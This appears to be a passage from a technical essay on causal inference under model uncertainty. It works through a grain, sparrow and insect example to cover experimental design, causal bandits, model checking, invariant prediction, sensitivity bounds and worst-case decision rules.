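An average effect can hide opposite effects in different places. Suppose farmers spray half the districts, and spraying stops insects from multiplying when sparrows disappear. Culling two flocks then reduces the harvest by two tonnes in an unsprayed district and increases it by two tonnes in a sprayed one. The average effect is zero, and an agent that looks only at the average will conclude that culling is harmless. To discover the interaction, it has to compare culled and unculled districts separately within the sprayed and unsprayed groups, or randomise spraying as well.

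Ten yes-or-no variables have ten individual effects, 45 possible interactions between pairs, 120 among triples and so on up to one involving all ten. Estimating them all takes all 1,024 combinations. Engineers usually run a carefully chosen fraction and accept that they cannot separate some effects from others. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example with three variables and four runs. Each setting is coded as −1 or +1, and the third variable always equals the product of the first two. The apparent effect of the third variable is then its own effect plus the interaction between the first two, and engineers can separate them only by assuming that the interaction is small.

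Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations requires weaker assumptions. In NIST's *Tabulated Designs*, 32 combinations of ten variables are enough to separate each individual effect from all pairwise interactions, although some of those interactions remain mixed with each other. With 128 combinations, an experimenter can estimate every individual effect and pairwise interaction, provided that larger interactions are negligible. In the grain example, assigning one district to each of the 128 combinations would give a fairly precise estimate of each effect, with a standard error of about 0.7 tonnes, because each estimate compares 64 districts with 64 others.

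| Aim, with ten yes-or-no variables | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Average effect of one variable on the harvest | 1 experiment with 2 settings |
| Whole graph, randomising one variable at a time | 9 experiments |
| Whole graph, randomising several at a time | 4 experiments |
| Individual effects on the harvest, separate from pairwise interactions | 32 combinations |
| All individual effects and pairwise interactions | 128 combinations |
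| Interactions of every size | 1,024 combinations |

The size of an intervention may matter as well. If insects multiply only when fewer than five flocks remain, culling two flocks yields 62 tonnes, as the agent predicted, and appears to support killing all the sparrows. The agent would need to try larger culls, including some that do serious damage in the test districts. Testing three levels of each of ten variables, rather than two, raises the number of combinations from 1,024 to 59,049.

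Hidden common causes are the worst difficulty for learning the whole graph. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) describes a case that fits the grain example. Suppose one unrecorded factor affects both sparrows and grain, and another affects both insects and grain. Experiments on one variable at a time may then fail to show whether sparrows affect grain only through insects or also by eating it. An experiment that sets both sparrows and insects can show this, because any effect sparrows still have on grain with insects held fixed must be direct. In general, some graphs of N variables require an experiment that sets N − 1 of them at once.

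Eberhardt also explains that these demanding experiments are unnecessary if we assume all effects are linear. Experiments on single variables are then enough, even with hidden causes. In the grain example, adding a flock reduces insects by one unit, and adding a unit of insects reduces grain by two tonnes, so each flock should add two tonnes of grain by reducing insects. In a trial, each extra flock adds only one tonne, so the flock itself eats the other.

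A less detailed graph is also easier to learn. In *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, Hou, Park and Li (2026) study a kind of graph that shows which variables are causally upstream of others but does not always distinguish direct effects from indirect ones. Intervening on each variable separately is enough to identify this graph, even with hidden causes and selective samples, and in the worst case it is necessary. For ten variables, this takes ten experiments and at most 250 statistical tests. Hou and colleagues applied their method to data from experiments that alter one gene at a time in lung cancer cells. These samples are selective because cells that die or fail quality checks are left out.

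Feedback makes causal structure harder to learn. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) gives a method for designing experiments on systems with both feedback and hidden causes. To find a hidden cause of two variables that also have a direct link, the method compares what happens when one variable is observed at a value with what happens when it is set to that value. For example, if districts that happen to have 18 flocks have different numbers of insects from districts where someone set the number at 18, a hidden factor may affect both flocks and insects. The method recovers every arrow and every hidden common cause, except between two variables that directly cause each other.

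Even a complete set of experiments may not reveal the causal graph. Eberhardt constructs two models that differ in whether one variable directly causes another, yet predict identical results for every possible experiment on the measured variables. So an agent that assumes nothing about interactions or hidden causes may fail to learn the graph even after meeting Manheim's demand. But if the agent can act only on the measured variables, the two models predict the same results for all its actions, so it loses nothing by not knowing which is true.

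### Choosing the next experiment

An agent can learn causal structure with fewer experiments by choosing each one based on the results so far. The usual principle is to pick the experiment with the highest expected information, which *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956. Two papers from 2001, one by Tong and Koller and one by Murphy, applied this principle to causal graphs.

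Suppose the agent assigns probability one half to sparrows controlling insects, one quarter to insects controlling sparrows, and one quarter to a hidden factor affecting both. If each experiment gives a clear answer, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. List the possible experiments. The agent can remove some sparrows or spray some insects.
2. Work out what each hypothesis predicts. Removing sparrows changes the number of insects only if sparrows control insects, and spraying changes the number of sparrows only if insects control sparrows.
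3. Calculate the expected uncertainty after each experiment. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which starts at 1.5 bits. Removing sparrows has an even chance of settling the question and otherwise leaves two equally likely hypotheses, for an average of 0.5 bits. Spraying leaves an average of 0.69 bits.
4. Run the experiment that leaves the least uncertainty, which is removing sparrows, then update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeat.

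If the insects do not respond to the cull, the agent can then spray to distinguish between the other two hypotheses. But it can already decide whether to cull sparrows, because both hypotheses imply that culling saves grain.

*Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025), which covers systems with feedback, instead chooses the experiment that leaves the fewest candidate causal graphs on average. *Causal Preference Elicitation* uses the information principle to choose questions for experts, who may be wrong. An agent could use it to decide whether to ask a biologist about sparrows and insects, which would not put any grain at risk.

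All these calculations start from the agent's own hypotheses. If the agent gives b = 1 a probability of zero, it expects to learn nothing from a cull and has no reason to run one for information. If it gives b = 1 a probability of 1%, it expects to learn at most 0.08 bits, so it will probably study other questions instead. An adaptive method can therefore neglect the mistake that matters most. An outsider who insists on a trial, or a rule that assigns some experiments at random, can produce evidence the agent would not have looked for.

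### Causal bandits

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. A standard bandit algorithm has to try every action. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) shows how a known causal graph can reduce the number of trials.

Their example is a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can control at most one of them, and she observes all three and the harvest. The algorithm has three stages.

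1. For half of the available seasons, the farmer changes nothing. The three factors vary independently and nothing else affects both a factor and the crop, so seeing wet soil is as informative as irrigating. The average harvest in naturally wet seasons therefore estimates the effect of irrigation.
2. She spends the other half testing the settings that rarely occurred naturally, dividing the seasons equally among them.
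3. She chooses the action with the best estimated result.

Lattimore and colleagues measure success by simple regret, the expected gap between the best action and the one the farmer finally chooses. With N factors and T seasons, simple regret is at most of order

√((m/T) log(NT/m)),

where m is the smallest whole number, from 2 up, such that at most m factors have a setting that occurs less than once in m seasons. An algorithm that ignores the graph cannot guarantee better than order √(N/T). If there are 100 factors and each takes its rarer value a quarter of the time, m is 4. Apart from constants and the logarithm, the graph cuts the bound to a fifth.

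This bound assumes that the graph is right, the farmer observes every factor, and the factors occur independently of each other. For more complicated graphs, the algorithm must also be given each action's effect on the direct causes of the harvest. *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2019) makes similar assumptions. In its experiments, where regret this time includes losses along the way, causal algorithms had about a third as much regret as standard ones after a few hundred rounds.

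A wrong graph can cancel these savings. Suppose insects drive away sparrows, but the graph treats sparrows as an independent cause of the harvest. In seasons when insects are plentiful, sparrows are naturally scarce and harvests are poor, so the farmer concludes that sparrows help. Because such seasons are common, the algorithm never tests a cull, which would have corrected the mistake.

### Acting without learning the graph

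*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2025) proves that when the causal graph is unknown, finding the direct causes of the reward and then experimenting only on those can waste effort.

In a version of their example, ten switches stay off unless someone turns them on. When two particular switches are both on, they turn on the other eight. Turning on this pair also brings a reward, and no other pair does. Once the agent finds the pair, it does best to keep choosing it. But this turns on all ten switches, so the agent cannot tell which ones produce the reward. To find out, it would have to try pairs that bring no reward.

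If an agent's chance of being wrong about the direct causes falls at least as fast as exp(−Tᵅ) over T rounds, then in some environments its total regret grows at least in proportion to Tᵅ. At the fastest rate, α = 1, the agent loses reward at a steady pace for as long as it runs. Shahverdikondori and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an extreme case. When variables also change by themselves, an agent that keeps taking the best action will learn some of the structure without losing reward.

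Their algorithms don't try to recover the graph, and in experiments they had as little as a twentieth of the regret of earlier methods. Being able to set more variables at once helps. If two of ten yes-or-no variables directly affect the reward, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(45T) when the agent can set two at a time, but only √(4.5T) when it can set five. Knowing how the ten variables affect each other does not lower this bound.

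So an agent can learn to act well while much of its causal model is missing. The result assumes no hidden variables and that every round starts afresh, which rules out irreversible actions.

### Other places and larger scales

A trial's result describes the districts that took part. Deaton and Cartwright stress that researchers need a further argument to apply it elsewhere, even to the population the participants came from. Participants are often those who were willing or convenient to study. They think trials are most useful when researchers combine them with other evidence to learn why something works.

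Transportability theory, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed, makes part of that argument exact. An analyst draws the causal graph, marks the variables that may differ between the two places, and checks whether trial results from one place and observations from the other determine the effect. In a simple case, the effect in the new place is

Σ (effect in the trial among districts of type z) × (share of type z in the new place).

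Suppose three-quarters of the trial districts were unsprayed. The two-flock cull lost two tonnes in those and gained two in the sprayed ones, for an average loss of one tonne. In a province where only a tenth of districts are unsprayed, the formula predicts an average gain of 1.6 tonnes. This prediction is correct only if the provinces differ in no other way that changes the cull's effect. The trial required no knowledge of insects or pesticide, but applying its result elsewhere does require some, which supports those who want a better model first. But the analyst needs to know only what changes the cull's effect, which is much less than the full graph.

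Another problem is that sparrows fly between plots, while the usual comparison assumes that what happens to one plot does not affect another. Suppose the agent culls two flocks from each of half the plots in a county, and the surviving birds spread out until every plot has 19 flocks. All the plots then harvest 59 tonnes, so the trial shows no difference between culled and unculled plots, even though the cull has reduced every plot's harvest by a tonne.

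The standard remedy is to choose at random which whole counties to cull, and to leave a gap between counties that few birds cross. The agent would then compare harvests of 58 tonnes in culled counties with 60 in the others. This design needs more plots for the same precision, because 100 plots in ten counties give closer to ten independent results than 100. The agent can also randomise the share of plots culled in each county to see how the effect changes as a cull spreads. It needs some knowledge of how far sparrows fly to decide how large an area to randomise.

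Measuring the result too soon can make a trial misleading, for example if insects take three years to multiply. Keeping some districts unculled for several years would reveal the loss, if the agent waits for the result before extending the cull. The agent could get an earlier warning by counting larvae, but only if someone suspects that larvae matter.

Without such a suspicion, the agent could record a hundred things in every district and follow up any that differ between the two groups. About five would differ by chance alone at the usual 5% significance level. A second trial that measured only the things that differed would remove most of these false positives and still show the rise in larvae.

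## The view that a wrong model can be tested and repaired piece by piece

The grain agent's model is wrong only about the link between sparrows and insects. A surveyor who counted both in many districts could show that they are related without knowing why. Someone could then correct that part of the model and leave the rest alone. Supporters of this approach think people can find and fix faults one at a time without having the correct model.

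### Checking a model without a rival

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses an agent already has, so an agent that has left out the truth needs another way to notice. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that good statisticians already use one. They fit a model, simulate new data sets from it, and see whether the real data look like the simulated ones. For a summary T of the data y, such as an average, they compute

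Pr(T(simulated data) > T(y) | y).

A probability very close to 0 or 1 means that the model does not fit in that respect, even if nobody has an alternative.

Suppose the agent applies this check to its records from 1,000 districts, where the number of flocks varies naturally around 20. The average harvest is 60 tonnes in both the simulations and the records, so the b = 0 model passes on the average. But the standard deviation of harvests is about 7.2 tonnes in the simulations and only 6 in the records, because districts with fewer sparrows to eat the grain have more insects. This mismatch shows that the model is wrong but doesn't identify the error. The correlation between sparrows and insects also differs between the simulations and the records, and this difference points to the missing arrow.

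Gelman and Shalizi recommend choosing summaries that would reveal the errors that matter. They borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which is a test that would probably detect an error if it were there. The average harvest is not a severe test of b, because the model would pass whatever the value of b.

In a study of American voters, Gelman's team first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that this assumption did not fit the data, so the team let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The team never calculated the probability that either model was true, and the improved model was not among the hypotheses they had been comparing with Bayes' rule. Physicists likewise knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems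 before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

Gelman and Shalizi add that an analyst with enough data could reject any model now used in social science. They therefore ask whether a model's misfit is bad enough to undermine the conclusions people want to draw from it.

### Replacing one mechanism

The case for local repair depends on modularity, the assumption that changing one causal mechanism leaves the others unchanged. If it holds, an analyst can correct the model's equation for one variable and keep the rest. For example, replacing the agent's P(I) with P(I | S) and keeping P(G | S, I) lowers its forecast for killing every sparrow from 80 tonnes to the correct 40. In the repaired model, b is a number to estimate, so the old model is the special case b = 0.

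A wrong model need not spoil everything an agent computes from it. The agent's harvest equation was sound, and the repair uses it. But an analyst still has to find the faulty equation and replace it with a better one.

### What different tests can detect

The independences that a causal graph implies can fail separately, which helps to locate a fault. For example, the grain graph with winter temperature added implies that temperature is unrelated to the harvest among districts with the same numbers of sparrows and insects. If cold winters still go with poor harvests in such districts, the harvest equation probably omits a cause, perhaps frost damage to seedlings, but the insect equation may still be correct.

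The agent's original graph fails a test of this kind. But the wrongly repaired graph, with an arrow from insects to sparrows, links all three original variables and implies no independences among them, so it passes every such test.

Confounding can be detected with a negative control, an outcome that the supposed cause cannot affect but a suspected confounder can. Suppose each district grows some grain under fine netting that keeps out both birds and insects. If the netted grain also does better where sparrows are common, something else, such as good soil, must be helping it. The test would not detect a confounder that does not affect netted grain, such as woods that attract sparrows and are bad for insects.

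Another test applies to instruments. An instrument is a variable that affects the supposed cause, affects the outcome only through that cause, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose officials order randomly chosen districts to cull, but some disobey, and some other districts cull without orders. Of the districts without orders, 70% do not cull and have a good harvest. Of the districts with orders, 60% do not cull and have a failed harvest. If orders affect harvests only through culling, a district that would not cull either way would have the same harvest with or without an order. No district could then fall into the first group without an order and the second group with one, so the two shares could not add up to more than 100%. They add up to 130%, so the orders must affect harvests in some other way, perhaps by taking workers from the fields. Judea Pearl derived the general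 form of this inequality in 1995. The test detects only large violations, and shares of 50% and 40% would have passed even if the orders did take workers away.

An analyst can also test the method that produced a graph, by running it on different subsets of the variables and checking whether the results agree. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that carries over to the grain records. Given sparrows, insects and winter temperature, the PC algorithm returns a graph in which sparrows control insects. Suppose tree cover increases sparrows, which reduces insects, but also shelters insects by exactly enough to cancel that reduction. Given sparrows, insects and tree cover, PC returns a graph in which insects control sparrows, so at least one of the two graphs is wrong.

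In 100 simulated data sets, Faller and colleagues found that the more a method contradicted itself, the further its graph tended to be from the truth. The correlation was 0.52 after adjusting for how densely connected the true graph was. When they used these contradictions to choose between two settings of an algorithm, they picked the better or an equally good one 72% of the time. But the absence of contradictions is weak evidence that a graph is correct. They describe a method that orders variables by a crude rule, draws every possible arrow and allows for a hidden cause of every pair. This method never contradicts itself because it leaves the size of every effect open.

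### Better than random, or true

An analyst who counts failed independences still needs to know how many to tolerate. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, compare the count with what chance would produce. They repeatedly shuffle the variables' names among the positions in the graph and count the failures for each shuffled version. If more than, say, 5% of the shuffled versions have no more failures than the original, the original counts as falsified.

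Half of the independences implied by a widely accepted graph of what determines cars' fuel consumption failed when tested, as did 22% of those implied by a graph of a software system. Both graphs still did clearly better than randomly shuffled versions of themselves. On protein signalling data, a graph produced by LiNGAM also did better than its shuffled versions, but one produced by NOTEARS did not.

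The test cannot evaluate the three-variable grain graph, because neither the original nor any shuffled version implies any independences. Adding winter temperature makes the test just barely possible. The four names can be assigned in 24 ways, and only the original assignment implies its particular set of independences, so the lowest possible rate is one in 24, or about 4%.

A causal graph can be better than random and still be far from correct. In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) show how to test whether a graph is the true one using a single unusual event. They rely on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. They calculate how surprising each variable's value is given its supposed causes, leaving out the variable where the anomaly started. If the remaining values are too surprising, they reject the graph.

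Suppose a disease cuts the number of sparrow flocks in one district from 20 to ten, and insects rise to 20 units. Given the natural variation in the agent's records, a departure that large would normally occur in about one district in 2,500. If sparrows control insects, ten flocks should lead to 20 units. If insects control sparrows, a disease of sparrows does not explain the rise in insects, which would have to be a rare coincidence. One diseased district can therefore distinguish two graphs that fit any number of ordinary records equally well.

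The method detects some errors better than others. It works when a graph gives an affected variable no affected causes, or treats the variable's effects as its causes. Orchard and colleagues tried it on a software system, using a graph based on the dependencies between services. The permutation test found this graph better than random, but the outlier tests rejected it for almost every fault that occurred in heavy traffic. The outlier tests rejected the graph of a laboratory light experiment, whose causes are well understood, no more often than expected by chance.

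### Stability across environments

Modularity also lets an analyst learn from differences between places, even without knowing exactly what caused them. If nobody interferes with the harvest's mechanism, the relation between the harvest and its direct causes should be the same everywhere. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this into a procedure.

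1. Choose a target variable and list every set of variables that could be its direct causes, including the empty set.
2. For each set, predict the target in every environment. Reject the set if the best-fitting equation or the size of its errors differs between environments.
3. Name as causes only the variables that appear in every set that survives.

Suppose hunters in some counties have reduced the average number of sparrow flocks from 20 to 16, for reasons unrelated to insects or crops. Insects there average 14 units instead of 10. If sparrows had no effect on insects, this average should not have changed, so the procedure rejects the empty set. The equation I = 30 − S fits both kinds of county, so the procedure names sparrows as a cause of insects. This finally shows that the agent repaired its graph wrongly.

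With the harvest as the target, two sets remain, sparrows alone and sparrows with insects. Only sparrows are in both, so the procedure doesn't establish whether insects affect the harvest. Adding counties where farmers spray would settle this, because the harvest there is better than the number of sparrows alone would predict.

If each test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of returning no false causes. It returns only the variables common to every set that passes, so whenever the true set passes, every variable returned belongs to it. With data from only one environment, the empty set passes, so the procedure returns nothing.

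The guarantee fails if the mechanism that produces the target differs between environments. For example, if hunters came mainly to counties where farmers had stopped spraying, insect numbers would have risen there even without the hunters. Hidden causes of the target also require a modified test, which takes much more computation.

### How observational estimates compare with trials

The most direct test of an estimate from records is to compare it with a randomised trial. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) reports the RCT-DUPLICATE project's comparisons for 32 drug trials. For each trial, the team used American insurance claims to find similar patients, compared people who had started the different treatments, and adjusted for recorded differences between them. The correlation between the database and trial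 results was 0.82, and 66% of the database estimates fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval.

For the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely, the figures were 0.93 and 88%, compared with 0.53 and 50% for the other 16. The team made this split post hoc, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but it suggests that many of the disagreements arose because the two studies measured somewhat different effects.

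The results from advertising are much less encouraging. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) analysed 663 experiments at Facebook, with more than 5,000 recorded features for each user. In the experiments, advertisements raised purchases and similar outcomes by a median of 5%, but the median estimate from the better of two observational methods was 24%. For earlier-stage outcomes, such as viewing a page, the medians were 29% in the experiments and 83% with the same observational method. An earlier comparison of 15 Facebook experiments (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) also found that observational methods often failed to match the experimental results.

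A likely reason for the contrast is that advertising platforms use complicated rules to show advertisements to the people they expect to respond, and the effect of those rules is hard to correct for afterwards. When doctors choose between two similar drugs, there may be fewer hidden differences between the patients who get each one. Whether the grain agent can trust its records would similarly depend on why some districts have more sparrows than others.

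### Models that state no mechanism

Some forecasts just extend a trend, so they have no causal graph to test. In *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models* (2012), Stuart Armstrong suggests imagining other histories that fit what we know about the world. A forecast is fragile if the past trend could easily have been different without changing the real outcome, or vice versa.

Armstrong applies this to the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of a new surge in economic growth, which relies on the timing of earlier surges such as the rise of farming. Hanson expects the new surge to come from copying brains onto computers. A different climate could have delayed farming by thousands of years without making brains any harder to copy, so Armstrong considers the forecast fragile. He finds it much harder to think of a small change that would have disrupted Moore's law, the regular doubling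 of computing power.

If we forecast that the village will harvest 60 tonnes next year because it always has, the forecast fails his test. We can imagine someone killing the sparrows next spring, which would change the harvest but not the past record. The planners could have imagined this too, but they would have expected the harvest to rise to 80 tonnes. The test can expose a hidden assumption, but we need causal knowledge to predict what happens when the assumption fails.

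Readers of the essay similarly objected that the result depends on which alternative histories the tester finds plausible. One added that an unknown cause behind the trend might make some of those histories less likely than they seem. Armstrong called the method informal and subjective, but thought it would still improve the debate because defenders of a forecast would have to state what they had taken for granted.

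### Checking the model inside an agent

All these tests assume that somebody can read the model, but an outsider may have only an agent's behaviour to go on. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks how much of the agent's behaviour in a new setting the outsider can predict. The paper assumes that the agent always picks the action its model rates highest, and that its model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the familiar setting.

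Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. Another drug then fixes everyone's blood pressure at the same level. They construct two models that agree on everything observed so far. Under one, 20% of patients now recover with A and 80% with B. Under the other, 80% recover with A and 40% with B. An outsider who had watched every earlier decision could not tell which treatment the system would choose, only that it must rate B somewhere between 40 percentage points worse than A and 80 points better.

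Watching the agent in several environments narrows such ranges, and so does knowing part of the causal structure. If the agent learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Even in the familiar setting, its behaviour cannot reveal some of its beliefs, such as whether a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group, which is one definition of a fair decision.

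The same problem arises with two grain agents, one that believes b = 0 and one that believes b = 1. As long as neither is allowed to cull, they make the same forecasts and the same decisions about spraying and storage. They first behave differently in the season when culling is allowed. An outsider could discover the difference earlier by asking each agent what it expects from a cull, or by putting it in charge of a simulated village. The simulation could reveal that one agent kills every sparrow even if it modelled the insects wrongly, but the outsider would have to know enough to recognise the killing as a mistake.

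### Finding the fault

A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Quine–Duhem thesis. Suppose the agent removes two flocks and harvests 58 tonnes instead of the 62 it expected. It could blame the weather or a careless count and still believe that b = 0.

Gelman and Shalizi reply that separate lines of evidence can often test the separate assumptions. If neighbouring villages that kept their sparrows harvested 60 tonnes as usual, the weather is probably not to blame. A second count can check the first. If a survey finds 12 units of insects instead of ten, that suggests the error is in the assumed link between sparrows and insects. The reply works less well for tests that combine many assumptions. Faller and colleagues acknowledge that when a method contradicts itself, the cause may be any of its assumptions or just a small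 sample. They also acknowledge that the graph the method produces from all the variables may even be correct.

Repeated repair can also fit noise. If an analyst tests 20 true independences at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail by luck. Eulig and colleagues show that the usual tests can give false alarms more often than their stated level. An agent that added an arrow after every failure could eventually link every pair of variables. Such a graph implies no independences, so no independence test could reject it.

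The remedy is to check each repair on new data, as with chance differences in a trial. Eulig and colleagues make the related point that independences an algorithm used to build a graph cannot also count as evidence for that graph.

### When a repair moves the error

Replacing P(I) with P(I | S) worked because the agent's harvest equation already described the direct effects of sparrows and insects correctly. Suppose instead that the agent started with the simple model G = 40 + S, which leaves out insects but gives the right harvest for every cull. A biologist then correctly adds that each missing flock means one more unit of insects, and that each unit destroys two tonnes. If the agent keeps its old estimate that each flock adds a tonne, it counts the insects twice and expects killing every sparrow to leave no harvest. The old estimate was a flock's total effect, but the agent now needs the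 direct effect, which is a loss of one tonne. Adding a cause to an equation therefore means re-estimating the strengths of the other causes in it.

Even a correct repair can make decisions worse if it removes an error that kept another from doing harm. An agent that believes sparrows have no effect on anything has no reason to kill them. If it then learns only that each flock eats a tonne of grain, which is true, it kills them all and loses 20 tonnes, because it still wrongly believes that sparrows do nothing to protect the crop. Measuring how much grain the sparrows eat would confirm the repair but miss the remaining error, which a trial cull would reveal.

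## The view that one can choose safely among several possible models

Several models often remain possible after testing and repair. For example, the records of sparrows, insects and grain fit one graph in which killing every sparrow reduces grain by 20 tonnes and another in which it increases grain by 20 tonnes. An agent can act without knowing which model is right by working out what each action would do under every model that might be true, then choosing an action that is acceptable under all of them. To do this, it needs a set of candidate models and a rule for choosing an action when they disagree.

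### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

In the 1950s, studies found that smokers got lung cancer about ten times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Nobody could rule out every confounder of this kind, so in 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong one would have to be to explain the association. If smoking had no effect, the confounder would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and people with it would need at least ten times the cancer risk of people without it. Such a powerful cause seemed unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

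Meeting both conditions exactly would still not be enough. A confounder with a ratio of ten on each side can make smokers' cancer rate at most 10 × 10 / (10 + 10 − 1), or about 5.3, times as high. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding (2017) introduced in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, is the smallest ratio that would be enough if it were the same on both sides. *Conducting sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* gives the formula for an observed risk ratio RR above 1:

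E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For smoking this is 10 + √90, or about 19.5.

Suppose harvests fail twice as often in districts with few sparrows. The E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Poor soil could explain the whole difference only if it were about 3.4 times as common in those districts and made failure about 3.4 times as likely, or if one of these links were weaker and the other stronger. An agronomist might rule that out for soil. But insects that drive away sparrows would also be a confounder, and could easily be that strong. The formula gives the strength a hidden cause would need, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether such a cause exists.

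### Bounds instead of estimates

When data and assumptions do not identify the exact size of an effect, they may still limit it to a range. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, starting with bounds that assume nothing about why some people or places received a treatment.

Suppose half of all districts culled their sparrows, and 40% of these had a good harvest, compared with 70% of the others. If every district had culled, the half that actually culled would have had the same results, and the other half could have had anything from no good harvests to all good ones. The share of all districts with a good harvest would therefore have been between 20% and 70%. By the same reasoning, if no district had culled, the share would have been between 35% and 85%. The effect of culling everywhere instead of nowhere is therefore between −65 and +35 percentage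 points.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide, so it always includes zero. The bounds therefore cannot show whether culling helps or hurts, although they can refute a claim that it adds 40 points.

A randomised trial narrows the range of possible effects even if many participants disobey. Suppose officials order randomly chosen districts to cull. Of the districts with orders, 20% cull and have a good harvest, 60% cull and have a poor one, and 20% refuse. None of the districts without orders cull, and 70% of them have a good harvest. Because the orders were random, we would expect 70% of all districts to have a good harvest if none culled. If every district culled, the share would be between 20% and 40%, depending on the harvests in the districts that refused. As long as the orders affect harvests only through culling, culling lowers the share of good harvests by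 30 to 50 percentage points. The agent can conclude that culling does harm without knowing why some districts refused.

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl solved the harder case, in which some districts may not cull when ordered to and others may cull when not ordered to. A district can respond to orders in four ways (always cull, never cull, obey or do the opposite), and its harvest can respond to culling in four ways, which makes 16 types. The trial's results restrict how common each type can be, and linear programming finds the largest and smallest effects that remain possible. *Nonparametric bounds for causal effects in imperfect randomized experiments* (2020) calls such bounds valid, because the true effect cannot lie outside them, and tight, because the data and assumptions allow every value inside them. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*, by Levis,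 Bonvini and colleagues, extends the bounds to use background information about each participant.

### Deciding with a range

Suppose studies like these show that b is between 0.3 and 1.2. Each flock removed changes the harvest by 1 − 2b tonnes, so a full cull could gain 8 tonnes or lose 28.

| Action | Change if b = 0.3 | Change if b = 1.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all 20 flocks | 0 | 0 | 8 |
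| Cull four flocks | +1.6 | −5.6 | 6.4 |
| Kill every sparrow | +8 | −28 | 28 |

An agent whose average value for b is 0.4 expects to gain 4 tonnes by killing every sparrow, so it kills them all. Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the agent picks the action whose worst result is best, so it leaves the sparrows alone. Under the minimax-regret rule, it picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. If it must choose between killing all the sparrows and killing none, it again spares them, because its largest possible regret is 8 tonnes if it spares them and 28 if it kills them. The agent can apply either rule without knowing the true value of b.

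The two rules give different recommendations when the agent can cull only some of the sparrows. If it culls a share f of the flocks, its regret is 8(1 − f) when b is 0.3 and 28f when b is 1.2. These are equal when f is about 22%, so minimax regret recommends removing about four flocks. If partial culls are impossible, the agent can get the same expected regret by culling all the sparrows with a probability of about 22% and none otherwise. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, notes that randomising in this way can improve the performance of rules such as minimax regret. If the agent randomised separately for each of many villages, it would be running a randomised trial.

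The agent may also have a noisy estimate of the effect. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of statistical decision theory, the minimax-regret rule is to follow the estimate if the data nearly identify the effect. If the data leave a wider range of possible effects, the rule is to randomise, with a probability that depends less on the estimate as the range grows.

Minimax regret and maximin differ more when a decision has lasting effects. Suppose the village will farm for ten seasons, and a noise-free harvest would reveal b. An agent that never culls may forgo 80 tonnes, while one that first removes two flocks and then does whatever is best has a maximum regret of 7.2 tonnes, so minimax regret strongly favours the trial. Maximin rejects it, because a trial might lose 2.8 tonnes and leaving the sparrows alone loses nothing. An agent that follows maximin would therefore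 never learn whether culling would have reduced the harvest.

### Worst cases over probabilities

Economists became interested in the worst-case rule partly because people seem to use it. If one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of red in the second urn can explain this, since a person who thinks red is unlikely there should prefer that urn when betting on black.

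Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 which preferences fit such a pattern. They assume, among other things, that a mixture of two equally attractive gambles is never worse than either, and that mixing two gambles with the same sure prize does not change which one a person prefers. People with these preferences act as if they choose the gamble f that maximises

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where u measures how much they value each outcome and C is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, called a credal set. If C puts the probability of red in the second urn anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of 0.4. The first urn offers 0.5. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) uses a similar pair of urns to motivate decisions with credal sets.

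The theorem doesn't specify which distributions belong in the set C. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) gives a method for choosing them. A decision maker starts with one approximating model and adds the models that would be hard to tell from it with limited data. An imaginary opponent then picks the most damaging model in this set, and the decision maker looks for the policy that does best against this opponent. The size of the set depends on relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An analyst can either cap the divergence or impose a penalty on the opponent that grows with it.

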